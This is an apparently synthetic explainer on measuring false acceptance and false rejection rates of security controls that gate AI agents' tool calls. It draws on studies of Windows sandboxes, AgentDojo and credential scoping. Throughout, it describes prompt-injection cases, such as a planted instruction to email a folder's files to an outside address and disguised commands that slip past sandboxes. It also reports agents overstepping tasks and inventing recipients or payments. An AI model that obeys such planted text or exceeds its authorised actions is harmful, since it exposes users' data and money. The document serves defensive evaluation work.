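# Measuring false acceptance and false rejection in security controls for AI agents, and separating out failures caused by the model

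## False acceptance and false rejection: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in several steps. It might search a mailbox, open a spreadsheet and then send a message. Because these calls have real effects, people who deploy agents often put a security control between the model and the tools. The control inspects each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves. It makes a false acceptance when it allows an action that nobody authorised, and a false rejection when it blocks a legitimate one. The false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR) measure how often each error happens. Both are easy to measure badly, mostly because the model also makes mistakes, and a model's mistake that reaches the control looks a lot like a mistake by the control.

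### An assistant that reads a folder and sends an email

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to read the files in a folder called `Q3-reports` and email a one-page summary to her manager. The language model cannot open a file by itself. The program around it supplies a list of tools, and the model answers with a structured request, known as a tool call, to run `read_file` on `Q3-reports/sales.docx`. The program runs the call and passes the text of the file back to the model, which then produces the next call. After a few reads, the model calls `send_email` with the manager's address and the summary as arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines tool calls broadly, as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, transmit or otherwise act on information, so reading a file counts as well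 as sending or deleting one.

A proposed action is a call that the model has issued but the program has not yet run, and this is what a control judges. The control may be a set of rules (only paths inside `Q3-reports`, only addresses at the company), a trained classifier, or a second language model that acts as judge. A sandbox, which fences off part of the computer so that forbidden operations fail, is also a control. Surapani and colleagues insist that the model's choice to call a tool is a proposal, which the system outside the model must decide whether to authorise. They also separate authorisation from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. For example, the assistant may have a valid password for the mail server but no authority to write to a stranger.

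A tester judges a control's decisions against a policy, which states which actions the agent may take. Here the policy might be that the assistant may read anything in the folder and may send one email, to the manager. The policy has to be separate from the control's own rules, because a control judged by its own rules could hardly ever be wrong. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a layered control for agents that run commands on a Windows machine. Each of his 313 test cases records the verdict that a policy should return separately from the verdict that the software did return.

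One of the files the assistant reads may contain a planted instruction, perhaps in white text on the last page, to send every document in the folder to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the file's contents as text, so it may follow the planted instruction, which is called prompt injection. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), whose test application closely resembles this assistant, describes such an attack, with the instruction inside a file labelled `project_summary.pdf`. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, because whoever wrote the file has no authority over the mailbox and uses the user's instead.

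In this setting, a hallucination is a model output with no basis in the task or the environment. It can occur without an attacker. After reading `sales.docx` and `costs.docx`, the model may request `forecast.docx`, which does not exist. It may also select a tool unrelated to summaries, or address the email to a made-up person.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A control that either allows or blocks, set against a policy that either authorises or does not, gives four outcomes.

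| | Policy authorises the action | Policy does not authorise the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Control allows it** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Control blocks it** | false rejection | correct rejection |

Each rate is a share of one column:

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{unauthorised actions that the control allowed}}{\text{all unauthorised actions}}$$

$$\text{FRR} = \frac{\text{authorised actions that the control blocked}}{\text{all authorised actions}}$$

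In an invented example, a tester collects 200 proposed actions from the folder assistant and labels 160 of them authorised and 40 unauthorised. The control blocks 8 of the 160 and allows 6 of the 40, so the FRR is 8/160, or 5%, and the FAR is 6/40, or 15%. The control issues 42 blocks, of which 8, or 19%, are mistaken. People do confuse this last figure with the FRR, but adding more unauthorised actions of the same kind would lower it without changing the FRR.

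Neither rate means much alone, because a control can have a FAR of 0 by blocking everything, which prevents the agent from delivering the summary, or an FRR of 0 by allowing everything. Jing uses the second case as his baseline. With no control in place, the agent's commands run directly, and his results table lists 0% false denials and 100% false allows. Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, since allowing everything in the invented example would still be "right" 160 times in 200.

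There is a single number that exposes both useless controls. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) summarises its results with Youden's J, which is recall (the share of hazardous cases that the control catches) minus the false-positive rate. In the terms above that is

$$J = 1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR}$$

The invented control scores 0.80, and the block-everything and allow-everything controls both score 0. J's weakness is that it weights a point of FAR and a point of FRR equally. Equal weighting is rarely appropriate for an assistant with access to a company mailbox, so J should supplement the two rates rather than replace them.

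Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give the same pair of rates a more careful form. They fix a gate G and a distribution over artifacts, where each artifact carries a known label y, and define

$$\alpha = P(G = \text{pass} \mid y = \text{defective}), \qquad \beta = P(G = \text{reject} \mid y = \text{conforming})$$

In this paper, α is the false-accept rate and β the false-reject rate. The gate checks finished work, such as whether a set of accounts reconciles after an agent has repaired it, so it is only analogous to a control on proposed actions, with "defective" corresponding to "unauthorised" above. The paper also requires both rates. It considers a gate that accepts everything worse than one that rejects everything, because the former also issues certificates that the work is done. Whether this ranking applies to a control on actions depends on what the agent can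 access.

Because the definition includes "a distribution over artifacts", a rate describes a control together with a population of test cases, never the control by itself. Jing's deployed configuration has a false-allow rate of 23.0%, apparently measured on the 74 openly dangerous operations in his benchmark, and it let through 7.7% of 117 attacks that disguised the dangerous command. Its false acceptance rate was therefore about three times higher for the open operations than for the disguised attacks, the opposite of what one would expect.

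The table has no row for an action that the control holds for approval. Jing's control can hold actions this way, and in his headline figures he counts a held action as executed, on the cautious assumption that the agent would approve its own request when no person is watching. Under his stricter alternative, an action counts as executed only if the control permits it outright or is explicitly overridden. The tester also has to choose between counting actions and counting whole tasks, which can give different totals. For example, *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that make payments, records 187 denied calls in 172 evaluations.

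### Other names, and two traps

Agent security researchers have not agreed on a standard vocabulary. Most of the terms they use fall into the following groups, though the exact counting rules differ between papers.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (FAR) | false negative rate, miss rate, false-allow rate, 1 − recall |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | false positive rate, false alarm rate, false-deny rate, unnecessary interruption rate, over-defense rate |

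The meanings of "positive" and "negative" depend on the field. In attack detection, a positive is an alarm, so a false acceptance (a missed attack) is a false negative. In a fingerprint reader, a positive is a match, so a false acceptance is a false positive. Papers on agents nearly always follow the detection usage. For example, *Parallax* (2026) reports a "false positive rate" that is an FRR, because it counts legitimate actions that were blocked. Its control blocked 0 of 50 such actions at the default settings and 18 of 50 at the strictest.

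Even a clear name may not show what a metric counts. The "hazardous-action miss rate" in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts an error from the model's provider as a miss, so server problems at the provider would raise it. The "unnecessary interruption rate" covers only 23 of the rules that lead to a denial, and the paper notes that this is not the total rate of interruptions in the product.

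The attack success rate (ASR) is a near relation of FAR and often passes for it. ASR is the share of attacks that reach their goal against the whole system, agent and control together. Take 100 poisoned files. Suppose the model follows the planted instruction in 30 of them and so proposes 30 malicious emails, of which the control stops 24. The FAR is 6/30, or 20%. The ASR is at most 6/100, and lower if one of the six emails bounces. Now put in a different model that follows the instruction 80 times. If the control still misses one email in five, the ASR rises to 16% although nobody has touched the control. For an attack that needs a single action,

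$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{model proposes the action}) \times \text{FAR} \times P(\text{goal reached} \mid \text{action allowed})$$

Abaev and colleagues call FAR and ASR "conceptually aligned". This is loosely true, but the two rates are equal only when every attack produces an action for the control to judge and every allowed action causes harm. A very low ASR may result entirely from the model's behavior.

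The name a paper gives a rate does not always show which quantity it measured. Jing's 7.7% "effective attack success" rate is a FAR, because his benchmark starts from commands already written, with no model that could decline to write them. He excludes five attacks so heavily disguised that Windows could not have run them, to avoid crediting the control with stopping them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) explicitly separates the two quantities. Its "unsafe execution rate" counts unsafe actions that succeeded, as a share of all attack or mismatch tasks, and is close to an ASR. A second rate counts improper requests that the system accepted at any stage, even as a draft that never took effect, because an accepted draft still leaves standing authority.

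The abbreviation FAR can mean "false acceptance rate", but some authors use it for "false alarm rate", which measures the opposite error. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), who study attacks through documents planted in an agent's shared memory, report an FAR of 0.000 for their method of tracing the document responsible. This is a false alarm rate, calculated over 14 benign scenarios. Misread as a false acceptance rate, it would imply that the method missed no attacks, but it missed 3 of the 24 attack scenarios that could be scored. Readers can tell which rate is meant from the denominator, which is the number of benign cases for false alarms and the number of attacks for false acceptances.

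"False rejection" has a second meaning. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a language model's refusal to answer a harmless question. The benchmark puts 2,635 harmful requests in finance, medicine and law to 19 models. A model that refused everything would score almost perfectly on these, so the benchmark also includes a test with safe prompts. The same reasoning applies to a control with a FAR of 0, but here no control is involved. If the folder assistant replies that it cannot look at private documents and never issues a call, the user doesn't get her summary, but the control has rejected nothing because it received no call to check.

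### The assumption behind the formulas

The false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) come from biometrics and access control. Abaev and colleagues adopted them from access-control evaluation to test a control for agents. For a fingerprint reader on an office door, FAR is the share of impostor attempts that the reader accepts, and FRR is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. A tester who knows whether the person is an employee or an impostor also knows how to label the fingerprint they present. Failed scans are an exception, and biometric testing has separate rules for them.

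For agents, this becomes the assumption that a legitimate request produces a legitimate action. The assumption fails when the language model that turns the request into an action hallucinates. In the earlier example, the tester might have labelled all 160 actions authorised because the requests were harmless, without checking the actions themselves. Suppose an inspection then shows that the model invented details in 5 of the 8 blocked actions, such as a path outside the folder or a recipient nobody had mentioned. Blocking those 5 was correct under the policy. Moving them to the unauthorised column lowers the FRR from 5% to 3/155, or 1.9%, and the FAR from 15% to 6/45, or 13.3%, although the control has not changed. The same labelling can also hide false acceptances, since an email to an invented address that the control let through would be counted as a correct acceptance.

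Published results include such cases. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews the false positives of a checker that holds agents to written rules, and describes two runs in which the agent had in fact made a mistake. In one, it sent an invitation to `dora@example.com`, an address it had made up. In the other, a banking task, it sent money to an account called `UNKNOWN_IBAN`. The task was benign, but no sensible policy would authorise that payment, so blocking it would have been correct.

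## Deciding what to count before testing starts

Two testers can run the same control on the same cases and publish different error rates without either making a mistake. They may differ on whether to count tool calls or whole tasks, or on whether a request for human approval counts as acceptance or rejection. Jing's study of a layered control for Windows agents is useful here because it gives enough detail for readers to recalculate several of its figures. It is a single-author preprint about one system on one machine, so it is better evidence about counting than about controls in general.

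His 313 test cases fall into five groups.

| Group | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | 54 | file work inside the workspace, read-only queries |
| Explicitly dangerous operations | 74 | deleting protected files, changing the Windows registry |
| Bypass attacks | 122 | dangerous commands in disguise, such as odd spellings of a file path |
| Attacks on the approval process | 31 | swapping a file after its approval, reusing an old approval |
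| Fault injection | 32 | a missing policy file, a log that the control cannot write to |

The control has two main layers. A policy gate checks each action against rules and returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask (a person must approve on the spot) or deny. Actions that pass the gate run inside an operating-system sandbox, which may still block them. For comparison, Jing gave three hosted language models a prompt that required approval for anything dangerous, and had each model judge 150 of the cases five times.

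### One call, one task or one session

Thirty of those 150 cases were benign, and each model answered every case five times, so each model also gave 150 answers about benign cases (the matching totals are a coincidence). With Claude Opus 5, the action did not run after 18 of these answers, of which 2 were refusals and 16 were responses that Jing's software could not parse. Counted by answer, benign non-execution is 12.0%. Jing then takes a majority vote over the five answers to each case, and only 1 of the 30 cases (3.3%) fails the vote.

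Many failures don't show up in the majority vote. The one case that failed the vote accounts for at most five of the 18 failed answers. If a majority means three answers out of five, the other 13 or more are spread over cases with no more than two each, so at least seven other cases had a failed answer. Counting a case as failed after any failed answer would give at least 8 failed cases out of 30, or 27%, from the same data.

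Jing compares the 3.3% with 11.1% for his own control, and warns against using the 12.0% because it is a rate per call. Using the 12.0% seems at least as defensible, because a deployed system would normally call the model once per action, and 12.0% estimates how often that one call fails. The 3.3% describes a control that calls the model five times and takes a vote.

When a task contains several different actions, counting by task rather than by call usually gives a higher rate. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested a control that drafts a plan from the user's request and checks every tool call against it. The test used logged runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. On 76 benign tasks, the strictest version flagged 25.0% of calls but 40.4% of tasks, because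 a task counts as flagged if any of its calls is flagged. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines its false positive rate the same way, as the share of safe runs with any intervention.

The call is the natural unit for diagnosing a control, because the control decides call by call and each error can be traced to a particular rule. Counting calls also gives the most data, though less than the number of calls suggests. Shavit's control, for example, judges every call in a task against the same plan, so one bad plan can produce several errors. The task is closer to what the user experiences, which makes it the better unit for deciding whether people will put up with the control. But longer tasks give the control more chances to make an error, so a per-task error rate measured on short test tasks will not carry over to longer work.

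A session, or a series of tasks in one sitting, is the right unit to count when the control's behaviour depends on what happened earlier. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, this mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user. A wrong block can therefore have a different effect at the end of a session than at the start, which a test of isolated calls would miss. But sessions are expensive to test, and a tester will rarely have many of them.

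A single results table may use more than one unit. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measures attack success and over-blocking per episode, but it measures recall (the share of violating calls that the control flags) per call. Subtracting its recall from 100% therefore won't necessarily give its attack success rate.

### Proposed, allowed, executed or effective

There are four events between a model's output and any harm. The model proposes an action, the control allows it, the computer executes it, and the action has the effect that the attacker or user wanted. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records such events separately. In its live experiment, a small language model (Qwen2 7B) had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the model sent the reply, it received a fake delivery receipt that contained an instruction to send a second email to an outside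 address.

The model attempted the second email in all 12 attack runs. The email went out in all 9 runs under the three policies that kept the permission to send after its last proper use, and in none of the 3 runs under a policy that withdrew each permission as soon as its step ended. A tester who counted attempts would find no difference between the policies. The result is only a demonstration, since the three repetitions produced identical sequences of actions and the successful policy used advance information about which permission each step needed.

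Most of Jing's figures stop at the second event. When he calls an action "executed" he usually means that the control permitted it. To check this, he ran 94 of the bypass attacks against the real sandbox and sorted what happened:

| Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Refused by the sandbox's tools or shell | 57 |
| Refused because nobody could approve | 4 |
| Refused by the agent itself | 5 |
| Could not run in the test layout | 10 |
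| Ran without effect | 11 |
| Ran with effect | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |

Jing counts 5 effective attacks out of 66, a rate of 7.6%. The 66 are those 5 plus the 61 that the sandbox or the approval step refused. Counting every attack that executed adds the 11 that ran without effect to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises the rate to 16 of 77, or 20.8%. A stricter definition of harm, which counts only attacks that escaped the sandbox's boundary, lowers the rate to 1 of 66, or 1.5%. That attack deleted a decoy file on a different disk volume. Of the other 4 effective attacks, three deleted files inside the workspace, and scratch files that the agent had made for itself contaminated the fourth.

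The 7.6% is close to the 7.7% that Jing had calculated for the full set of bypass attacks only by coincidence. His calculation also predicted 5 effective attacks among the 94, but none of those was among the 5 he observed.

Testers also need to decide whether to count attacks that could never take effect. The 7.7% is 9 of 117 because Jing left out the 5 bypass attacks that Windows could not have run. Including them would give a figure between 9 of 122 (7.4%) and 14 of 122 (11.5%), depending on how many the gate permitted. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring harm, but they are valid tests of whether the gate recognises a forbidden request.

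For false rejections, the choice of event to count determines which layer the failure is attributed to. Jing first reported that the deployed control denied 11 of the 54 normal operations, or 20.4%. He based this figure on assumptions about what the sandbox would refuse instead of running the operations in it, and those assumptions wrongly treated 5 read-only operations as writes. Removing those 5 leaves 6 of 54, or 11.1%. The policy gate denied none. It allows writing to the temporary area as well as the workspace, while the sandbox allows writing only in the session's working directory, so the sandbox refused some actions that the gate had approved. A tester who counted only the gate's denials would report 0%, even though one normal operation in nine would fail for the user.

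The correction is open to bias because the review Jing describes covers only the 11 denials, and reviewing denials alone can lower the false rejection rate but never raise it. Checking a sample of the permitted operations in the real sandbox would have removed that bias.

An action can also look harmless when the model proposes it but turn out to be harmful. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. The agent proposes exactly that command and Claude Code's automatic mode allows it, but the tool also overwrites a source file. Allowing the command is a correct acceptance if the command is judged by its text, but a false acceptance if the policy covers effects.

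A tester measuring how well the control decides should count the actions it allows, because what happens afterwards depends on other parts of the system. Estimating damage requires counting the effects of those actions. A study can report both, as *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) does for controls on robots and other physical agents. It reports how often a dangerous instruction gets past the control and, separately, how often the hazard then occurs. The second figure is typically lower.

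### Scoring "ask" when nobody is there to answer

A verdict of "ask" is neither an acceptance nor a rejection until somebody replies, and most tests have nobody to reply. How much depends on the scoring rule is clear from the materials of a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Before the study, an automatic reviewer judged 18 actions by a simulated assistant. It allowed 8 and escalated 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. If those 7 count as unauthorised and the other 11 as authorised, the rates are:

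| An escalated action counts as | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| blocked | 0 of 7 (0%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| executed | 7 of 7 (100%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |

So the same 18 verdicts describe either a control that never misses or one that stops nothing.

Jing's headline figures count "ask" as executed, although in his actual system a request that nobody answers expires as a denial. Counting "ask" as executed avoids understating false acceptance but can understate false rejection. Counting it as denied does the reverse, so no single treatment avoids both problems. Claude Opus 5 asked for approval in 42 of its 150 answers on benign cases (28.0%), and none of these count as failures. Jing's stricter rule would add them to the 18 existing failures, raising benign non-execution by call from 12.0% to 40.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked in 62.7% of its answers on benign cases, yet its published rate of benign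 non-execution is 0 of 30.

Deployed products handle unanswered approval requests in different ways. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs unattended in its default mode, it denies calls that need approval unless the operator has set up a rule or program to approve them. In automatic mode, however, the first time the agent reads a file outside its working directories, an interactive user gets a prompt, but an unattended run reads the file without one. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option in its coding agent, Codex, that sends approval requests to a separate reviewer agent. In that setup the reviewer is part of the control, so its mistakes should count in both the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

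Some evaluations avoid deciding how to count requests for user confirmation by turning them off. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-on skills that agents load, can ask the user to confirm a risky operation, but its evaluation allows actions by default and does not rely on confirmation. Its results therefore give little information about how often users would be asked. *ToolSafe* (2026) has a middle label, "controversial", and two scoring modes. The strict mode treats controversial calls as unsafe, and the loose mode treats them as safe. The paper reports the strict results as more conservative, which is true for missed attacks but not for false alarms.

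"Ask" may also be the correct answer. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models seek permission when they should, three annotators independently labelled 156 proposed actions. The majority chose "ask" for 71 and "act" for 69. A policy that can only authorise or forbid has no correct label for those 71. It is better to give each test case one of three expected verdicts, publish the full counts of allow, ask and deny, and then calculate FAR and FRR by treating "ask" as the real deployment will, which for an unattended agent often means denial.

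### Recorded actions or a live agent

In a fixed-action test, the tester feeds recorded or constructed actions to the control with no live model choosing them. In a live test, an agent carries out the task and the control acts on whatever the agent proposes. Jing's main benchmark is a fixed-action test, which is clearly better for comparing versions of a control because every version faces the same actions. To measure what the sandbox contributes, he also ran fixed attack commands with the sandbox on and again with it off. Among 88 valid pairs, 45 attacks changed from refused to executed when the sandbox was off, and none changed the other way. With a live agent, some of that difference might have come from the model choosing other commands the second time.

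Running real attacks can damage live systems. In Jing's first attempt with the sandbox off, two commands reached the live installation through a network path and deleted a protected file. A check after each case caught the deletion, and he restored the file and repeated the run without such commands.

The main weakness of a fixed-action test is that the agent can't respond to a block. Shavit, whose results come from replaying logs, explains that replay overstates security because a live agent might reach the attacker's goal by another route. It also understates usefulness because it counts every blocked task as a failure, when a live agent might have found another way to finish. He had a rough check on the effect on usefulness from live runs of an existing defence that gives the agent only the tools relevant to its task. With that defence, 69.7% of benign tasks succeeded, slightly more than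 with no defence. His own list of permitted tools works in much the same way but scored 60.1% under replay. Replay probably accounts for some of that gap, though the two defences are not identical.

What an agent is told when a control blocks it can also affect whether it completes the task. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ran live agents on customer-service tasks with a control that checks tool calls against a formally specified policy. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the control, 70.9% when a blocked agent received feedback, and 68.9% when it received a bare denial. Only the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% was statistically significant. Replaying recorded runs could not have measured the effect of feedback, because a recorded agent cannot respond to it.

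*SafeMCP* (2026) offers a rule for choosing between the two tests. A control that can only stop a run may be tested on logs, since nothing follows the stop, while a control that changes what the agent does next needs a live test. The rule is sound as long as a block ends the run. Many agents receive an error message and continue, so even a control that can only block actions will change the rest of their task.

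Live tests can fail to produce evidence about false acceptance. To supplement his replay, Shavit ran 20 attacks on a newer model, GPT-5.2, without a defence. The planted text reached the model every time, but the model never followed it. There was nothing for a control to stop, so he did not run the defended versions. In live tests, the model can also make mistakes on benign tasks, and these need to be separated from the control's mistakes.

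If there is money for only one test, a fixed-action test is better for comparing or repairing controls, and a live test is better for deciding whether to deploy one. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, uses both. The same control checks prepared single actions and then supervises full tasks, where the agent may revise a blocked action a limited number of times before the run counts as a failure. The two sets of results should be reported separately, as they are in *CreepScope*. In Yu and colleagues' 96 replayed cases, a successful attack means only that a permission was still available, whereas in the live runs it means that a particular email was sent.

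### What to fix in writing before the first run

If these conventions are changed once the results are in, readers need to be told, or they can't tell whether a new definition was chosen because it is better or because it improves the results. Shavit first counted an attack as successful if the control missed its first malicious call. He then tested a version of the control that lets the agent read the user's own data unchecked, saw that this changed which call came first, and added a measure that ignores such reads. The attack success rate for that version is 11.4% on the original measure and 2.0% on the new one. The new measure is sensible, since reading a mailbox does no harm until something leaves it, and Shavit reports both figures and says when he introduced the second.

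A short document, dated before the first run, should state:

- the unit of count, and how several verdicts combine into one result (any block, a majority, or the final outcome);
- the event that counts as an acceptance, and whether "the control" means one layer or all of them;
- the expected verdict for every case, with "ask" among the options, and the score for a request that nobody answers;
- the grounds for excluding a case or run, and whether the results will also appear with those cases left in;
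- whether the actions are fixed or live and, if live, what the agent receives after a block and how often it may retry;
- how reviewers will check disputed results, including a sample of those that look correct.

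## Measuring false acceptance

To measure a false acceptance rate (FAR), a tester needs many unauthorised actions to submit directly to the control. Attacking a live agent produces some unauthorised actions, but that test measures the attack success rate (ASR).

### From the attack to its effect

An attack on an agent has to get through four steps. The planted text must reach the model, which won't happen if the agent never opens the poisoned file. The model must then propose the unauthorised action, the control must allow it, and the action must have the intended effect. The earlier formula for ASR treated the first two steps as one. For an attack that needs a single action, separating them gives four rates, each measured only on the cases that got through the step before:

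$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{proposed} \mid \text{reached}) \times P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{proposed}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{allowed})$$

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is $P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{proposed})$. The other three rates depend on the agent, the model and the tools. When an attack needs several actions, the control has several chances to stop it, so the product needs extra factors.

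In this invented example, a tester runs 1,000 attacks against each of three combinations of control and model. Model A rarely follows planted instructions, while model B often does.

| | Weak control, model A | Strong control, model B | Weak control, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the model | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Model proposed the action | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Control allowed it | 20 | 20 | 200 |
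| Action took effect | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| **FAR** | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| **ASR** | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15% |

The weak control with model A has the same ASR as the strong control with model B, even though the weak control misses 50% of the harmful actions it checks and the strong one misses 5%. A company that bought the weak control because of its 1.5% ASR would discover the high miss rate when it switched to model B. The test with model A is also poor evidence about the control, because only 40 of the 1,000 attacks produced an action for it to check.

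The denominator matters even when a rate is called FAR. Abaev and colleagues define FAR as the number of times misleading input gets past the security mechanism, divided by all non-legitimate attempts. If every poisoned input counts as an attempt, whether or not the model acted on it, the weak control with model A has a FAR of 20 in 1,000, or 2%, by this definition.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, running each scenario ten times per model. In each run, the model fetched content for a legitimate task, found an instruction planted in it, and made its next request. The testbed recorded that request once and submitted it unchanged under four authorisation schemes, resetting the environment each time. One scheme used a broad credential, a valid access token with no limit on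 actions or resources. The other three limited the agent to the actions and resources its task needed.

With the broad credential, the results were:

| Model | Valid decisions after reading the planted text | Unauthorised requests | Requests that executed | Executed, as share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% |
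| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% |

A broad credential should accept any action on any resource, so its FAR is 100% for every model. The share of decisions that ended in an unauthorised execution still varied by a factor of four between models. Someone who tested only Qwen3 might conclude that the credential stopped nine in ten attacks, even though it stopped none.

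Gemma made more unauthorised requests than Llama 3.1, but only 71% of them ran, compared with 93% of Llama 3.1's, so slightly fewer of Gemma's decisions led to an unauthorised execution. Across the five models, 405 of the 2,054 unauthorised requests failed even though no rule forbade them. Hagverdiyev warns against crediting such failures to the restricted credentials. A tester can identify them by also running each attack under a permissive scheme.

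None of the 2,054 unauthorised requests executed under any of the three restricted schemes, which Hagverdiyev accepts was the expected result. The study labels a request unauthorised if its action and resource are missing from the task's permitted list, and the restricted credentials enforce the same list, so a scheme that works as designed will almost certainly score zero. The list also cannot catch misuse of a permitted action, as when the agent in an earlier pilot repeated a legitimate payment under a restricted credential.

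Testing every scheme on the same recorded requests did not make the estimates more precise here, although such pairing can do so without more runs. The restricted outcome was always zero, so all the variation came from the broad credential, and pairing the requests could not reduce it.

### Execution and lasting change

Executing an unauthorised request can do harm without leaving a lasting change, as when an agent reads out a private file. Hagverdiyev therefore defines harmful execution and residual state change (a difference that remains in the system afterwards) as separate outcomes. The study's figure of 1,649 harmful executions counts the requests that ran, so it doesn't show how many left lasting changes and isn't a complete measure of harm. To measure lasting change, a tester has to compare the files, balances and calendar entries before and after the run. Disclosures need a separate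 check of what left the system.

Automatic scorers can get the last step wrong. The same study includes a small test on the AgentDojo benchmark, where one of the banking scorers can flag an attack as successful because money went to the attacker, without checking whether the payment also disclosed the information the attack was meant to obtain. The payment alone counts as success if the tester is measuring theft, but not if the tester is measuring disclosure.

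The small test also illustrates the first step in the chain, which is the attack reaching the model. In 24 runs with planted text and a broad credential, the text reached the model in only 15. The scorer flagged 11 attacks as successful, which is 46% of all runs but 73% of the runs in which the text reached the model, assuming that all 11 are among those 15. With six hand-picked tasks and one small model, neither percentage is strong evidence about agents in general, but the gap between them is large enough that a report should state how many attacks reached the model.

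### Injected instructions and real sessions

Most of the material for live attacks comes from benchmarks of injected instructions. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, which are combined within each of its four suites to make 629 pairs in total. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten application scenarios and includes attacks through the agent's stored memory. These benchmarks test the whole chain, so they are good for comparing complete systems. The number of pairs exaggerates their variety, since each AgentDojo attack goal is reused with many user tasks.

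Benchmarks are less useful for measuring a control when the model ignores most of the attacks. Li, He and colleagues (2026) had this problem with ASB in *ToolFence*. Attacks through memory alone succeeded in fewer than 5% of 400 cases, so differences between defences were hard to measure. They switched to a mixed set of 800 cases that also includes instructions planted in tool outputs. This was sensible, but the resulting attack success rate depends on the mixture they chose.

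The scoring rule can also give a control too much credit. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports the share of malicious traces (recorded sequences of an agent's actions) that its control blocks at or before the injected action. Under this rule, a control that wrongly blocks a harmless file read at the start of the trace would count as having stopped the attack. Evaluators can avoid this by recording which action the control blocked and why.

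Actions from real sessions can include things that no benchmark designer thought of, such as an agent deleting far more than the user asked with no attacker involved. Anthropic has used a set of real overeager actions to test the classifier in Claude Code. Such actions best show what a control will face in use, but they are hard to turn into a false acceptance rate. Somebody has to decide afterwards what the user had authorised, often from a vague request. Collections of these actions also tend to contain incidents that somebody noticed. If a control was already running, the actions it stopped may be missing, which would make that control look worse than it is.

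Labels can be uncertain even in a purpose-built set. In the credential study, two labelling passes by Anthropic's Claude agreed on whether the action was authorised in all 128 scenarios, but agreed on whether it was harmful in only 104. A human reviewer then checked all 24 disagreements and 16 other cases, and confirmed the final labels. This difference in agreement is one reason to define false acceptance by authorisation and measure harm separately. Hagverdiyev also ran every attack action in the environment before involving a model, which guards against the unrunnable payloads that Jing had to exclude.

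### Changing one detail of an authorised task

A tester can avoid depending on the model by starting from a legitimate task and making one of its actions wrong. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a control that authorises specific actions instead of whole tools. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it exceeds $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. Chase receives the signed text of the request, and a language model at the bank turns it into code. A fixed procedure then uses that code to derive the one payment the bank should expect. If Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi, and the user is asked about any other payment. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent cannot invent one.

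To build an attack, the tester replays the sequence of calls that completes the benign task and then makes a change of one of three kinds:

- **A security-sensitive argument.** The payment goes to another account, or the amount becomes $301.
- **An extra tool.** The agent calls a tool that the task never uses.
- **A skipped condition.** The payment goes ahead although the balance is below $1,000.

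The attack produces the bad action every time, no matter how well the model would have resisted it. This fixes the first two rates in the chain at 1, so the test measures FAR directly. Because the rest of the run is legitimate, the test also shows whether the control can detect a small departure from the task. It cannot measure how often a real agent would propose such an action.

Their tests used AgentDojo's four suites and a new shopping suite with more steps and conditions:

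| Suite | Benign tasks | Wrongly stopped | Forced attacks | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Slack | 19 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Workspace | 40 | 0 | 205 | 0 |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Shopping | 5 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **0** | **634** | **0** |

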